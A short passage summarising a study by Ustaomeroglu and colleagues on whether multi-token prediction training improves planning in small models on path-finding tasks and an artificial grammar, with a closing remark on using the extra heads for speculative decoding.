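On the longer paths, training on several tokens raised accuracy by 25 points. The prompt's states were also more evenly informative about the later nodes, and the ratio between the alternative path and the decoy rose from 1.45 to 1.82. On the shorter paths, the difference in accuracy was within the variation between training runs, and the ratio fell from 7.60 to 6.29. In the artificial grammar, the information declined slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that planning did not differ consistently between the two kinds of training.

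The gain therefore seems to depend on whether a task is hard to solve one token at a time. In path-finding, the first step is the hard one, because the model must choose a branch before writing anything that shows where it leads. These were small models on artificial problems, so the 25 points can't be carried over to current large models. For those, the more predictable benefit is speed, because the extra heads can draft tokens for speculative decoding without a separate model.
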